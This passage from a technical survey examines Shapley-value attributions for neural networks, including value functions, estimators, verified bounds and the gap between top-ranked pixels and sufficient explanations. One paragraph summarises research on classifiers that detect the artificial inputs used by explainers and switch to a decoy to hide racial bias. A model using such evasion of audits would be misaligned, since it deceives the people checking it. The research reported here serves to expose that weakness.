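The scores must therefore add up to 3.5 − (−1) = 4.5. Under Lundberg and Lee's rule for linear terms with independent features, a feature's score is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. Pixels 3 and 4 get 1·(1 − 0.5) = 0.5 each, and pixel 5 gets −5·(0 − 0.5) = 2.5.

For pixels 1 and 2, the expected contribution of the maximum starts at 3·(2/3) = 2. As soon as either pixel is known to be 1, the maximum is 1 and the contribution is 3, whatever the other pixel does. The earlier arrival adds 1 and the later one adds 0, so each scores 0.5. The result is

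(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 2.5)

Changing the reference moves pixel 5 from last place to first, although the network, the image and the formula are the same. Pixel 5 is dark, so removing it changes nothing when the baseline is black. Under the uniform background, an absent pixel 5 is half lit on average, which lowers class A's score by 2.5 points, so revealing that the pixel is dark raises the score. Two other references give different scores again.

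| Absent pixels replaced by | v(∅) | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Uniform background | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Mid-grey | −1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| White | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Mid-grey is the average image of the uniform background, so Lundberg and Lee's linearity assumption would produce that row. It ranks pixels 1 and 2 above pixels 3 and 4, while the full average ties all four. They differ because the maximum of two average pixels is 0.5, but the average of the maximum of two pixels is 2/3.

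As with reversal, a pixel's Shapley value depends on the choice of output. If f is the score for class A alone, pixel 5 gets a value of zero under every background.

A marginal score also depends on how unusual a feature's value is. Suppose pixel 3 averages 0.9 across images and pixel 4 averages 0.1. On the toy input they would score 0.1 and 0.9, even though the network treats them identically. Sundararajan and Najmi regard this as a violation of symmetry. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, disagree. They argue that the scores explain why this output differs from the average output, and that a value further from its own average contributes more to that difference. Both descriptions are accurate, but on the second reading a high rank reflects the data as well as the network.

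### Inputs unlike any real data

Baseline and marginal values both require the network's output on artificial images. A black baseline replaces some of the original pixels with black, while a background sample replaces them with pixels from another image. Kumar and colleagues describe a dataset whose third feature is always the product of the first two. The marginal calculation fixes the first two and takes the third from another example, so the resulting inputs almost always break this rule. The training data contained nothing like these inputs, yet the model's outputs on them affect the explanation of an ordinary input.

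Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited this to hide discrimination. They built classifiers that used only a sensitive attribute, such as race, on inputs that looked real. When a detector judged an input to be artificial, the classifier switched to a harmless decoy feature. With one decoy, SHAP did not rank the sensitive attribute first for 84% of test cases in COMPAS, a dataset on the risk of reoffending, 100% in a dataset on crime in US communities, and 85% in one on German credit.

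The detector sometimes mistook real inputs for artificial ones, so the altered classifiers agreed with the original biased ones on only 91%, 75% and 80% of test cases respectively. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) later reduced the effect of the attack by detecting anomalous behaviour. SHAP was easier to defend than LIME because its altered inputs are more realistic.

### Conditional expectations

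The third value function, the one in Lundberg and Lee's definition, avoids such mixtures by filling in absent features only with values that fit the present ones:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

If the known pixels show the left half of a handwritten 3, the average covers only images with that left half. *shapr* (2025), which presents software for conditional Shapley values, argues that marginal values can mislead when features depend strongly on one another, partly because the model's output on implausible combinations matters little in practice. *InstaSHAP* (2025) similarly objects that baseline and marginal values give too much weight to the model's algebra and too little to the statistical structure of the data.

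When features are independent, knowing some of their values gives no information about the others, and Sundararajan and Najmi prove that the marginal and conditional versions then give the same scores. The toy network's scores for the uniform background are therefore also its conditional scores. The two versions can differ for real images, because their pixels are far from independent.

When features are dependent, the conditional method can give a non-zero score to a feature that the network does not use. Janzing and colleagues use a model f(x1, x2) = x1 with two binary features that are always equal to each other and take the value 1 with probability 0.5. At (1, 1), knowing either feature raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, so the conditional scores are 0.25 each. The marginal scores are 0.5 and 0. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a linear model of diabetes progression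 that used three of ten available features. The conditional method gave non-zero scores to the other seven.

Suppose the toy images have a sixth pixel that always matches pixel 5 and that the network ignores. Under the marginal function, pixel 5 still scores 2.5 and pixel 6 scores zero. Under the conditional function, the value of either pixel determines the other, so they score 1.25 each, and pixel 6 ranks above four pixels that the network uses. With five such copies, pixel 5 and its copies score 2.5/6 ≈ 0.42 each, which puts pixel 5 below pixels 1 to 4. Pixel 5 still belongs to every sufficient explanation over the full input range, because that guarantee also covers inputs where pixel 5 differs from its copies.

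Kumar and colleagues prove more generally that adding a duplicate of one feature can change the scores of all the others, even if the model behaves identically on real data. Two fairness audits of the same model could therefore disagree just because one auditor included a redundant column.

Whether it is a mistake to credit a feature the model doesn't use depends on what the attribution is meant to measure. Janzing and colleagues treat a prediction as a causal system whose inputs are the numbers that enter the algorithm. To find the effect of some inputs, we set them and let the others vary as they usually do, regardless of how the features are related in the outside world. This gives the marginal expectation. Janzing and colleagues conclude that Lundberg and Lee's independence assumption leads to the right quantity, and that attempts to approximate the conditional expectation more closely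 make SHAP worse.

An auditor may instead want to detect a lending model that ignores race but uses a neighbourhood code that predicts it. The conditional score for race can reveal this connection, while the marginal score is always zero. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) separate the two ideas of irrelevance behind these scores. A function may not depend on a feature, or the feature may carry no statistical information about the outcome. Neither idea matches the formal definition of irrelevance, which is based on the minimal sufficient explanations of a single prediction.

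Conditional values are also much harder to compute. An exact calculation needs a conditional distribution for each of the 2ⁿ sets of features, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that these distributions are typically unknown. Using the training data directly doesn't solve the problem. Sundararajan and Najmi consider an input whose every feature value is unique in the data. Once any one feature is known, only that input matches, so the first feature added gets all the credit. Averaging over the orders then gives every feature the same score, regardless of the model. Accepting training examples with similar values breaks the tie, but the scores then depend on how similar the values must be.

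### Which version a score refers to

The same name can refer to different value functions. "Interventional" usually means marginal, but *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses it for replacement values that follow the causal structure of the data. "Marginal" can also mean either drawing all the absent features together from one background example or drawing each one separately. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate the difference with the function x1·x2 and data that contain only (0, 0) and (1, 1), equally often. Drawing both features together gives an average output of 0.5, while drawing them separately gives 0.25. At (1, 1), where the output is 1, the scores therefore add up to 0.5 with the first method and 0.75 with the second.

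Researchers have not agreed on a default either. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* describes the conditional version as standard. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026), which computes guaranteed bounds on Shapley values for neural networks, uses the same word for the marginal version. Sarpong and Commey ask authors to state which one they computed. The background matters just as much for the toy input. Against black, the four highest-ranked pixels are 1, 2, 3 and 4, the only set of four that is not sufficient over the full range.

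## Computing Shapley values for a neural network

The toy network has 2⁵ = 32 subsets of pixels, so a few lines of code can evaluate them all. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels and about 10²³⁶ subsets. Nobody can run a network that many times, so nearly every Shapley value published for an image is an estimate, and a pixel's rank depends partly on the estimator.

### Which models allow exact values

No algorithm is likely to compute exact Shapley values for neural networks in general without visiting every subset of features. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, proved that when features are independent, computing the Shapley values is as hard as computing the model's average output. One direction follows from efficiency, the property that the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output. Subtracting the sum of the scores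 from the output therefore gives the average. In the other direction, the scores can be computed from the model's average outputs under different feature probabilities, and the number of averages needed grows only linearly with the number of features.

Logistic regression passes a weighted sum of its inputs through an S-shaped function called the sigmoid. Van den Broeck and colleagues show that computing its average output is #P-hard, even if all inputs are equally likely. This means the problem is at least as hard as every problem in #P, a class that contains counting problems such as finding how many truth assignments satisfy a logical formula. Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, so a fast algorithm for the average output would also give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. A single sigmoid neuron is a logistic regression, so the result also applies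 to sigmoid networks.

Computing Shapley values remains hard even with a single baseline, where there is no average to compute. In *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) built sigmoid networks that behave like a weighted vote with a quota. One can tell from a voter's Shapley value whether that vote can ever change the result, a problem known to be hard. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) finds that computing exact values for binarized neural networks remains hard even at constant depth, but becomes tractable when both width and sparsity are fixed.

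Shapley values are tractable for linear regression, decision trees, and ensembles that add up the outputs of many trees, but Marzouk and colleagues show that they are intractable for ensembles whose trees vote on a class. Tractability also depends on the value function. When the distribution is a dataset, baseline and marginal values for a decision tree can be computed in polynomial time, while computing conditional values is NP-hard.

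All these results concern the worst case. Vidal and Ferry point out that hardness rules out an algorithm that solves every instance in polynomial time (unless P = NP), but that solvers often handle large instances of hard problems in practice. The toy network is an easy instance because its only interaction is between pixels 1 and 2.

### Sampling orders

The simplest estimator draws a random order of the features, adds them one at a time and records each change in v. Averaging each feature's changes over many orders gives an estimate of its Shapley value. With a single baseline, one order takes n + 1 runs of the network, or 785 for an MNIST digit. With a background of 100 images, each subset needs 100 runs, so one order takes 78,500. Lundberg and Lee describe an older version that samples separately for each feature, which takes more runs because the features don't share them.

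The error comes from sampling the orders at random. In the toy network with a black baseline, pixels 3, 4 and 5 each contribute the same amount in every order, so one order gives their exact scores. Pixels 1 and 2 each contribute either 3 or 0, depending on which of the two comes first. After m sampled orders, the standard error of each of their estimated scores is 1.5/√m.

This is enough to change the ranking. The exact scores put pixels 1 and 2 at 1.5, above pixels 3 and 4 at 1. With ten orders, there is a 34% chance that one of the substitutes comes first at most three times, which gives it a score of 0.9 or less and drops it below pixels 3 and 4. With 100 orders, the chance of such a drop is below 0.1%. Ranks are least stable for pixels whose effect depends strongly on other pixels.

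### KernelSHAP and its weighted regression

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, turns the averaging problem into a regression problem. It takes the linear explanation model e, which predicts a subset's value as φ₀ plus the scores of its members, and fits it to the values v(S) by minimising the weighted squared error

Σ_S π(S) · [v(S) − e(S)]², with π(S) = (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|)]

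Here C(n, k) is the number of subsets of size k. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the model must match v exactly on both. For the toy network, subsets of one or four pixels have weight 1/5, and subsets of two or three have weight 1/15. Lundberg and Lee proved that if the sum covers all subsets, the best-fitting coefficients are the Shapley values.

In practice, KernelSHAP samples a limited number of subsets with probabilities proportional to these weights and fits the linear model to them. Each run of the network helps determine every coefficient. On decision trees with 10 and 100 features, Lundberg and Lee got more accurate estimates this way than by sampling feature orders with the same number of model evaluations. They still used 50,000 samples to explain MNIST digits pixel by pixel.

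KernelSHAP introduces error by leaving out subsets. This error does not change the total, because the infinite weights on the empty set and the full set N force the scores to add up to v(N) − v(∅) however few subsets the regression uses. A correct total is therefore no evidence that the individual scores are right.

Most implementations also use paired sampling, evaluating each sampled subset together with its complement. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) explains why this works so well. Any value function splits into an even part, which is the same for a subset and its complement, and an odd part, which changes sign between them. Shapley values depend only on the odd part, and pairing removes the even part from the regression.

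In the toy network with a black baseline, v({1}) = 1.5 and v({2, 3, 4, 5}) = 3.5, a difference of −2. In the linear model, this difference is φ₁ minus the other four scores, or 2φ₁ − 5, because all five scores add up to 5. So φ₁ = 1.5. Three more pairs of complementary sets give the scores of pixels 2, 3 and 4, and subtracting these four scores from 5 gives the score of pixel 5. Including the black and the complete image, this takes 10 runs instead of 32. The scores are exact because at most two pixels interact at a time in the toy network. With interactions among three or more pixels, pairing complementary sets reduces the error but doesn't remove it.

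### Better choices of subsets

KernelSHAP's sampling probabilities are a sensible but unproven heuristic. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, replaced them with leverage scores, a standard measure of how much a data point matters to a regression. Computing these scores usually requires a pass over all the data, in this case all 2ⁿ subsets, but Musco and Witter proved that the score of a subset S is proportional to 1/C(n, |S|). Their method, LeverageSHAP, can therefore pick a size from 1 to n − 1 uniformly at random, and then a random subset of that size.

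For an image with 784 pixels, KernelSHAP draws about 14% of its samples from subsets that contain exactly one pixel or all but one. LeverageSHAP draws about 0.3% of its samples from these subsets and more from subsets of intermediate size.

Musco and Witter prove that on the order of n log n + n/ε evaluations are enough, with high probability, for a fit whose squared error is at most 1 + ε times the best possible. This bounds how far the estimates can be from the true scores, but the bound is looser when the value function is far from linear, because even the best fit then has a large error. The bound is on the total error over all features, so two pixels with close scores can still swap ranks. In their experiments, LeverageSHAP had roughly half the average error of the optimised KernelSHAP in the widely used SHAP library.

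Both methods fix their sampling rule before computing any values. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses subsets adaptively. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates its own uncertainty, to the values observed so far, then evaluates the pair of complementary subsets that should most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values. An earlier version of the idea could take hours or days to choose its subsets, and ShapleyOG cuts that overhead by a factor of up to 1,634. At equal total time, it had lower errors on average than non-adaptive estimators when each evaluation took at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand evaluations were enough. For faster networks, it is better to use the time to evaluate more subsets.

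### DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP

Unlike the estimators so far, which treat the network as a black box, DeepLIFT uses the network's layers. Shrikumar and colleagues proposed it as a remedy for saturation. It runs the network on the image and on a reference input and records how much each unit changes between the two. It then works backwards from the output and gives each connection a multiplier, which is the lower unit's contribution to the upper unit's change divided by the lower unit's own change. Multipliers combine across layers as slopes do in the chain rule. The pixel scores add up to the full change in output, and computing them takes about as much work as computing a gradient.

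Lundberg and Lee noticed that DeepLIFT approximates Shapley values if the features are independent and the network is linear. Their DeepSHAP computes exact Shapley values for each small component, such as a single ReLU or a max-pooling unit (which outputs the largest of its inputs), and uses them to set DeepLIFT's multipliers. These values are easy to compute. For a max-pooling unit with M inputs, for example, their algorithm takes a number of steps proportional to M² instead of M·2ᴹ.

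The error arises when DeepSHAP chains the components together, since Shapley values of parts do not generally combine into the Shapley values of the whole. For the toy input with pixel 2 dimmed to 0.9 and a black baseline, the exact scores of pixels 1 and 2 are 1.65 and 1.35. DeepSHAP computes these scores exactly if the network has a max-pooling unit. But if the network computes the same maximum as x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2), the ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 0.1, so its multiplier is 1. Pixel 1 then gets a score of 3, while pixel 2 gets 3 · 0.9 = 2.7 directly and −2.7 through the ReLU, for a total of 0. DeepSHAP can therefore give different scores for two networks that have the same output on every image, which can't happen with exact Shapley values.

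### Integrated and expected gradients

Integrated gradients follow the straight line from a baseline b to the input x and average the gradient along it:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ evaluated at b + α(x − b), dα

This is the Aumann–Shapley value, an extension of the Shapley value to players that can join in arbitrarily small amounts. Suppose we cut each pixel's change from the baseline into thousands of equal pieces and add all the pieces in random order. At any moment, we have added about the same fraction of every pixel's change, so the image moves almost exactly along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Adding up each pixel's tiny contributions gives the integral.

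Software replaces the integral with an average over T points, which takes T forward and backward passes. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation*, use the class score as the output because gradients of the probability vanish where the sigmoid is flat. Using too few points causes numerical error. For the saturated function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) between 0 and 2, five evenly spaced points that end at x = 2 give a score of 0.8 instead of 1. The approximate scores may not add up to f(x) − f(b), so their sum is a useful check. A gap means that T is too small.

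Using more points does not turn integrated gradients into ordinary Shapley values. For the dimmed toy input, the integrated-gradients scores of 3 for pixel 1 and 0 for pixel 2 are the correct Aumann–Shapley values. When both pixels are fully bright, their values are equal and the gradient is undefined at every point on the line from black.

Expected gradients average integrated gradients over many baselines from a background dataset. To save time, software usually computes each gradient at a random point on the line from a random baseline to the input, which adds sampling error. With the uniform background, pixels 1 and 2 almost never tie on the way to the original toy input. The pixel with the brighter baseline value gets the credit, and each pixel has the brighter value half the time. The result is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 2.5), the same as the marginal Shapley values. The two methods may disagree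 on other inputs or networks.

### FastSHAP

All these methods repeat their computation for every image. FastSHAP instead trains a second network, the explainer, that takes an image and returns all its scores in one forward pass. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) describes FastSHAP's training objective as a weighted squared error over random subsets, much like the KernelSHAP regression but spread over many inputs. Training the explainer is worthwhile for someone who needs thousands of explanations. However, the error in the scores depends on how well the explainer has learned, and more computation at the time of use doesn't reduce it. An image unlike those in the training set may get poor scores without any warning.

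### Superpixels

Another way to reduce the computation is to use fewer players. In an image, each player can be a superpixel, a group of neighbouring pixels that the calculation adds or removes together. An 8 × 8 grid of superpixels reduces an MNIST digit from 784 players to 64, although 64 players still have 2⁶⁴ subsets, which is more than 10¹⁹.

Grouping changes the ranking because a pixel's rank then depends on the other pixels in its group. Suppose we put toy pixels 1 and 5 in one group and pixels 2, 3 and 4 in the other, with a black baseline. The first group raises the margin by 3 if added first and by 0 if added second, so it scores 1.5. The second group raises the margin by 5 if added first and by 2 if added second, so it scores 3.5. Pixel 1 tied for first when pixels were scored individually, but its group scores lower than the other. Dividing by group size gives 0.75 and about 1.17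 per pixel, so pixel 1 still ranks below pixels 3 and 4.

In this example, each group's score is the sum of its pixels' scores, but that isn't true in general. Suppose a model multiplies three features, all equal to 1, and the baseline is 0. Each feature scores 1/3. If the first two features are grouped, the group and the third feature each score 1/2. The third feature's score rises because the other two now count as one player, although the model and the input are the same. Computing exact scores for superpixels is therefore a different problem from computing them for pixels, and the superpixel scores may not equal the summed pixel scores.

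### Verified SHAP

To measure an estimator's error, we need the true Shapley values, which researchers could long compute only for very small networks or for models such as trees. Boetius and colleagues extended this to larger networks with VeriSHAP, an algorithm that uses techniques from neural network verification. It computes a lower and an upper bound on each Shapley value and tightens them until they meet.

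To compute the score of a feature i, VeriSHAP divides the subsets without i into branches. A branch consists of all subsets that include certain features and exclude certain others, with the rest undecided. For each branch, the algorithm needs the branch's total weight in the Shapley formula and a range for the contribution of i.

The range comes from bound propagation, which verifiers use to bound a network's output over a region of inputs. Verifiers work with continuous inputs, but a feature is either present or absent, so VeriSHAP gives each undecided feature a switch m that can take any value from 0 to 1. It then feeds the network m·x + (1 − m)·z, where z is the baseline value. Bounds that hold for all these mixtures also hold when the feature is absent (m = 0) or present (m = 1). On three small datasets, Boetius and colleagues found that this relaxation loosened the bounds very little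 compared with bound propagation itself.

The weight has a simple formula. If a branch includes r features and has decided on s features in total, its weight is

1 / [(s + 1) · C(s, r)]

To see why, suppose every feature arrives at a random time between 0 and 1, and feature i arrives at time t. The r included features all arrive before i with probability tʳ, and the s − r excluded ones all arrive after i with probability (1 − t)ˢ⁻ʳ. The average of tʳ(1 − t)ˢ⁻ʳ over t is r!(s − r)!/(s + 1)!, which matches the formula. The undecided features don't affect the weight, so it is quick to compute even if the branch contains billions of subsets.

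VeriSHAP multiplies each branch's lower bound by the branch's weight and adds up the results to get a lower bound on the Shapley value. It computes the upper bound in the same way. If the gap between the two bounds is too wide, it splits a branch in two, including an undecided feature in one half and excluding it from the other.

For pixel 1 of the toy network with a black baseline, the first branch contains all 16 subsets of the other pixels. Pixel 1 contributes between 0 and 3 to each subset, so its score is also between 0 and 3. Splitting on pixel 2 gives two branches, each with weight 1/2. Pixel 1 contributes exactly 0 if pixel 2 is present and exactly 3 if it is absent, so two branches are enough to compute the score, 0/2 + 3/2 = 1.5, without evaluating all 16 subsets.

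This works only if the bounds reflect that pixels 3 and 4 add the same amount with and without pixel 1. Interval arithmetic would bound the two outputs separately and give a range of −2 to 2 for a contribution that is always 0. VeriSHAP mainly uses CROWN-IBP, which tracks linear relations. For a fully linear model, such bounds give the exact scores without splitting.

The implementation partitions all 2ⁿ subsets once and bounds v instead of the contributions to avoid repeating work for each feature. It can stop splitting a branch as soon as v is constant there. On the toy network, 12 such branches are enough to compute all five scores.

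### Sizes and run times

Boetius and colleagues compared VeriSHAP with ExactSHAP, an optimised program that enumerates every subset. They trained small networks on standard tabular datasets and explained ten test cases from each dataset, using 100 background samples. The table gives median times in seconds. "Within 10%" means no score can differ from the midpoint of its bounds by more than 10% of the network's output. A dash means the method ran out of memory or reached the 600-second limit.

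| Dataset | Features | ExactSHAP | VeriSHAP within 10% | Within 1% | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 16 | 4 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| German | 20 | 9 | 16 | 19 | 20 |
| Mushroom | 22 | – | 17 | 20 | 25 |
| Default | 23 | – | 127 | 132 | 133 |
| Auto | 25 | – | 81 | 213 | 316 |
| Steel | 27 | – | 37 | 322 | – |
| Breast Cancer | 30 | – | 49 | 322 | – |
| Annealing | 38 | – | 269 | – | – |
| Sonar | 60 | – | 13 | – | – |

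Enumeration is faster than VeriSHAP up to 20 features, but runs out of memory beyond that. VeriSHAP computes exact values at 25 features and useful bounds at 60. The number of features does not reliably predict difficulty. VeriSHAP came within 10% in 13 seconds on Sonar, which has 60 features, but found no tight bounds on three other datasets with 28, 56 and 58 features. The width of the first bounds predicts the number of branches much better, so a user can tell early whether to wait.

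On the Mushroom dataset, run time grew only linearly with the number of parameters, in networks with up to 32,768 hidden units. These networks had nearly the same accuracy and probably similar decision boundaries, so run time might grow faster on a harder task. Changing the activation function from ReLU to tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, increased the time to compute exact values from 25 seconds to 670.

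Boetius and colleagues explained a network's score for the class "4" on an MNIST "2", using a black baseline and an 8 × 8 grid of superpixels. VeriSHAP found the exact values in 34 seconds, and its bounds showed the main pattern after 25. It could do this because v was constant over many of the 2⁶⁴ subsets. The black baseline must account for part of that, since removing a superpixel that is already black changes nothing. The number of subsets therefore overstates how hard this case was, and the result doesn't show that computing exact scores for 784 separate pixels is feasible.

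### Errors in the estimators

Boetius and colleagues used exact scores to check the estimators on networks too large for enumeration. LeverageSHAP had lower errors than KernelSHAP, confirming earlier results on smaller problems. TreeMSR fits an ensemble of trees to the value function and uses the ensemble's Shapley values as a starting point. Its accuracy relative to the other two varied widely between datasets, which earlier tests on tree-based models had not made clear. An estimator's accuracy on tree-based models is therefore a weak guide to its accuracy on neural networks.

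A single estimate takes much less time than VeriSHAP, but its error is unknown. To measure the error, Boetius and colleagues ran each estimator 100 times with as many samples as the graphics card could hold. The 100 KernelSHAP runs took 346 seconds on Mushroom and 351 on Auto, longer than VeriSHAP needed to compute the exact values. Neither KernelSHAP nor TreeMSR reached VeriSHAP's accuracy within the available memory.

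Bounds also show which parts of a ranking are certain. If one pixel's lower bound is above another's upper bound, the first pixel must have the higher score. On the toy input, the margin is 3.5, and bounds within 10% of it allow an error of 0.35 either way, so the ranges for pixel 1 (true score 1.5) and pixel 3 (true score 1) may overlap. Bounds within 1% allow an error of 0.035, which is small enough to prove that pixel 1 scores higher.

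### The right number for which target

More samples or tighter bounds reduce estimation error but do not change which Shapley values are being estimated. For example, ten sampled orders may wrongly rank pixel 1 below pixel 3 against a black baseline, and further sampling will correct this. But if the exact scores rank pixel 5 last against black and first against the uniform background, the difference is not due to estimation error, and the user has to decide which value function fits the purpose. Agreement between two estimators does not help with that decision, because both may be accurate for an unsuitable value function.

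The estimators also do not all approximate the same quantity. KernelSHAP with a background dataset approaches the marginal Shapley values, while integrated gradients approach the Aumann–Shapley value. Boetius and colleagues acknowledge the published criticisms of SHAP and say they aim to compute the values, not to defend the axioms. Their proofs concern a weighted average over subsets of pixels, with absent pixels set to baseline or background values. Even an exact score therefore does not guarantee that the prediction stays the same when some pixels are held fixed and the others take any other values.

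## Why pixels outside the top-ranked set can change the prediction

We can treat the k highest-scoring pixels as the reason for a prediction and ignore the rest of the image only if no joint change to the remaining pixels can alter that prediction. The scores don't guarantee this, because each one describes a single pixel. Changing several of the remaining pixels together can alter the prediction even when the top-ranked set contains every pixel with a positive score.

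### One change, an average and a minimum

A sensitivity score compares the network's output at two points, the input and a copy with one pixel altered. A Shapley value averages over many altered copies. With a background distribution, it depends on v(S), the average margin when the pixels in S keep their values and random values fill the complement. Sufficiency depends on the lowest margin instead:

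w(S) = min g(x_S, z_S̄) over all z in the perturbation region

The set S is sufficient if the average w(S) is positive. The average can be positive even when the minimum is negative, as happens with the toy input when the pixels outside S vary uniformly over the full range.

| Pixels held | Average margin v(S) | Lowest margin w(S) | Share of random fills predicted B |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 5} | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
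| {3, 4, 5} | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| {3, 5} | 2 | −0.5 | 0.5% |
| {1, 2, 3, 4} | 1 | −1.5 | 30% |

With {3, 5} held fixed, the network predicts B only if 3·max(x1, x2) + x4 is at most 0.5, which requires pixels 1 and 2 to be nearly dark and pixel 4 to be fairly dark. This happens in one random fill out of 216. A single such case makes the set {3, 5} insufficient, even though cases this rare barely affect an average.

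A large drop in a pixel's contribution barely changes the average if the drop is narrow. Suppose we use three more ReLU units to add a notch to pixel 4's contribution, so that it falls by an extra 4 points at x4 = 0.5 and is unchanged below 0.495 and above 0.505. The notch lowers the average contribution by only 0.02, so pixel 4's Shapley value against the uniform background rises from 0.50 to 0.52 and the other pixels' values stay the same. Deletion, reversal, the gradient and Shapley values against black don't change, because none of them evaluates the network inside the notch. Integrated gradients from black pass through the notch, but they don't change either, because its downward and upward slopes cancel. Dimming pixel 4 to 0.5 now gives a margin of −1 even with every other pixel unchanged, so pixel 4 has become necessary and {1, 5} is no longer sufficient.

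Raskutti and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a feature can be irrelevant to a function. A feature is globally irrelevant if changing it never changes the output, whatever the other features are. It is locally irrelevant if this holds in some neighbourhood of the input, and pointwise irrelevant if the gradient with respect to it is zero at the input. Under suitable smoothness conditions, global irrelevance implies local irrelevance, which implies pointwise irrelevance, but the reverse implications fail. For example, when pixel 2 is dimmed to 0.9, small changes to it have no effect, but it affects the output once pixel 1 goes dark.

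### The top of the toy ranking

In the toy example, pixel 5 can change the prediction even though its score is zero. Against a black baseline, the scores are (1.5, 1.5, 1, 1, 0), so pixels 1 to 4 account for the whole attribution of 5. With those four pixels held fixed, the margin is 3.5 − 5·x5. It reaches zero at x5 = 0.7, and any brighter value of pixel 5 makes the network predict B.

The scores add up correctly, but pixel 5 is dark in both the input and the baseline, so the calculation never includes a case where it is lit. Which pixels are sufficient to preserve the prediction also depends on the perturbation region. If pixels can change by at most 0.4, holding pixels 1 to 4 fixed is sufficient, but so is holding only pixel 5, the lowest-ranked pixel.

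The uniform background gives the scores (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 2.5), which moves pixel 5 to the top. For k = 3, the top-ranked set always guarantees the prediction, because every set of three that includes pixel 5 is sufficient. For k = 2, the result depends on how the software breaks the tie among the other four pixels. The set {1, 5} guarantees the prediction, but {3, 5} does not.

They tie because random values for pixels 1 and 2 already add, on average, 2 of the 3 points that their maximum can contribute. In the worst case, however, the unknown pixels add nothing, so adding pixel 1 to {5} raises the lowest margin by 3, while adding pixel 3 raises it by only 1.

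The problem can occur even without a tie. If the weights of pixels 3 and 4 were 1.1 instead of 1, each would score 0.55 and rank above pixels 1 and 2. The top two pixels would be {3, 5} or {4, 5}, with a lowest margin of −0.4, while the lower-ranked pixel 1 would still form a sufficient set with pixel 5. A better background therefore corrects the score of pixel 5 but can still leave pixels 1 and 3 in the wrong order.

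A mid-grey baseline ranks pixels 1 and 2 directly below pixel 5, so its top two pixels are sufficient. But this depends on the constant 1.5 in the score for B. Shapley values of the margin are averages of differences, so the constant cancels out. If we raise the constant to 3.2, the network still predicts A, with a margin of 1.8, and every pixel keeps its Shapley value. However, the lowest margin for {1, 5} falls to −0.2, so that set is no longer sufficient. Adding the next pixel in the mid-grey ranking gives {1, 2, 5}, whose lowest margin is also −0.2 because pixel 2 is a substitute for pixel 1 and adds nothing in the worst case. The set {1, 3, 5} is sufficient, with a lowest margin of 0.8. Two networks can therefore have the same Shapley values but different sufficient sets.

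### The dark parts of a handwritten "2"

Wu and colleagues illustrate the same problem with the MNIST "2" whose verified explanation includes dark background pixels. The dark pixels along the left and in the middle help to rule out a "0" or a "3", and without the white pixels at the bottom, the digit might pass for a "7". Wu and colleagues divide the image into three segments and note that an explainer that selects whole segments would choose the two that seem informative. A person would probably agree and disregard the background.

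The altered digits in that figure are illustrations, not outputs of the verifier. However, for each pixel in the explanation, the method does produce a counterexample that changes the prediction. In these counterexamples, that pixel and pixels outside the explanation may change together, so a test that alters one pixel at a time could miss them.

A Shapley ranking with a black baseline would leave out these background pixels. Every completely black pixel scores zero, so it can't rank above a stroke pixel with a non-zero score when pixels are sorted by absolute value. Using other digits as the baseline can give these pixels credit, because other digits have strokes there, but the resulting score is still an average.

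Wu and colleagues also describe a hypothetical skin-diagnosis model whose explanation mentions only the patient's lesions. If patients with similar lesions but different skin tones receive different diagnoses, the explanation is wrong and may conceal a bias. Skin tone is in the complement, the set of features the explanation leaves out, and changing it is realistic.

### The impossibility theorem

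The toy examples do not show whether a better attribution method could avoid these failures. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general limit for complete and linear methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Completeness and linearity correspond to the efficiency and additivity axioms of the Shapley value.

The theorem also assumes that some of the baseline distribution lies outside the neighbourhood of the input that the user is asking about, and that the model class is rich enough to combine different behaviours near the input with suitable piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet the second condition.

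Suppose a user applies some rule to the attribution to decide whether brightening a pixel slightly would raise the output. The rule has a rate of correct "yes" answers and a rate of correct "no" answers, each measured on the models where it does worst. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that these two rates cannot add up to more than 1, which is the total for a coin flip that ignores the attribution.

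A complete score combines the model's value at the input with its behaviour far from the input, so we can change the behaviour nearby and compensate elsewhere without changing the score. In the toy network with a uniform background, pixel 3 contributes x3 to the margin, and its score is its contribution at x3 = 1 minus its average contribution. The table replaces that contribution with other functions made of two straight pieces that meet at x3 = 0.8.

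| Contribution at x3 = 0, 0.8 and 1 | Score of pixel 3 | Change in margin if pixel 3 dims from 1 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
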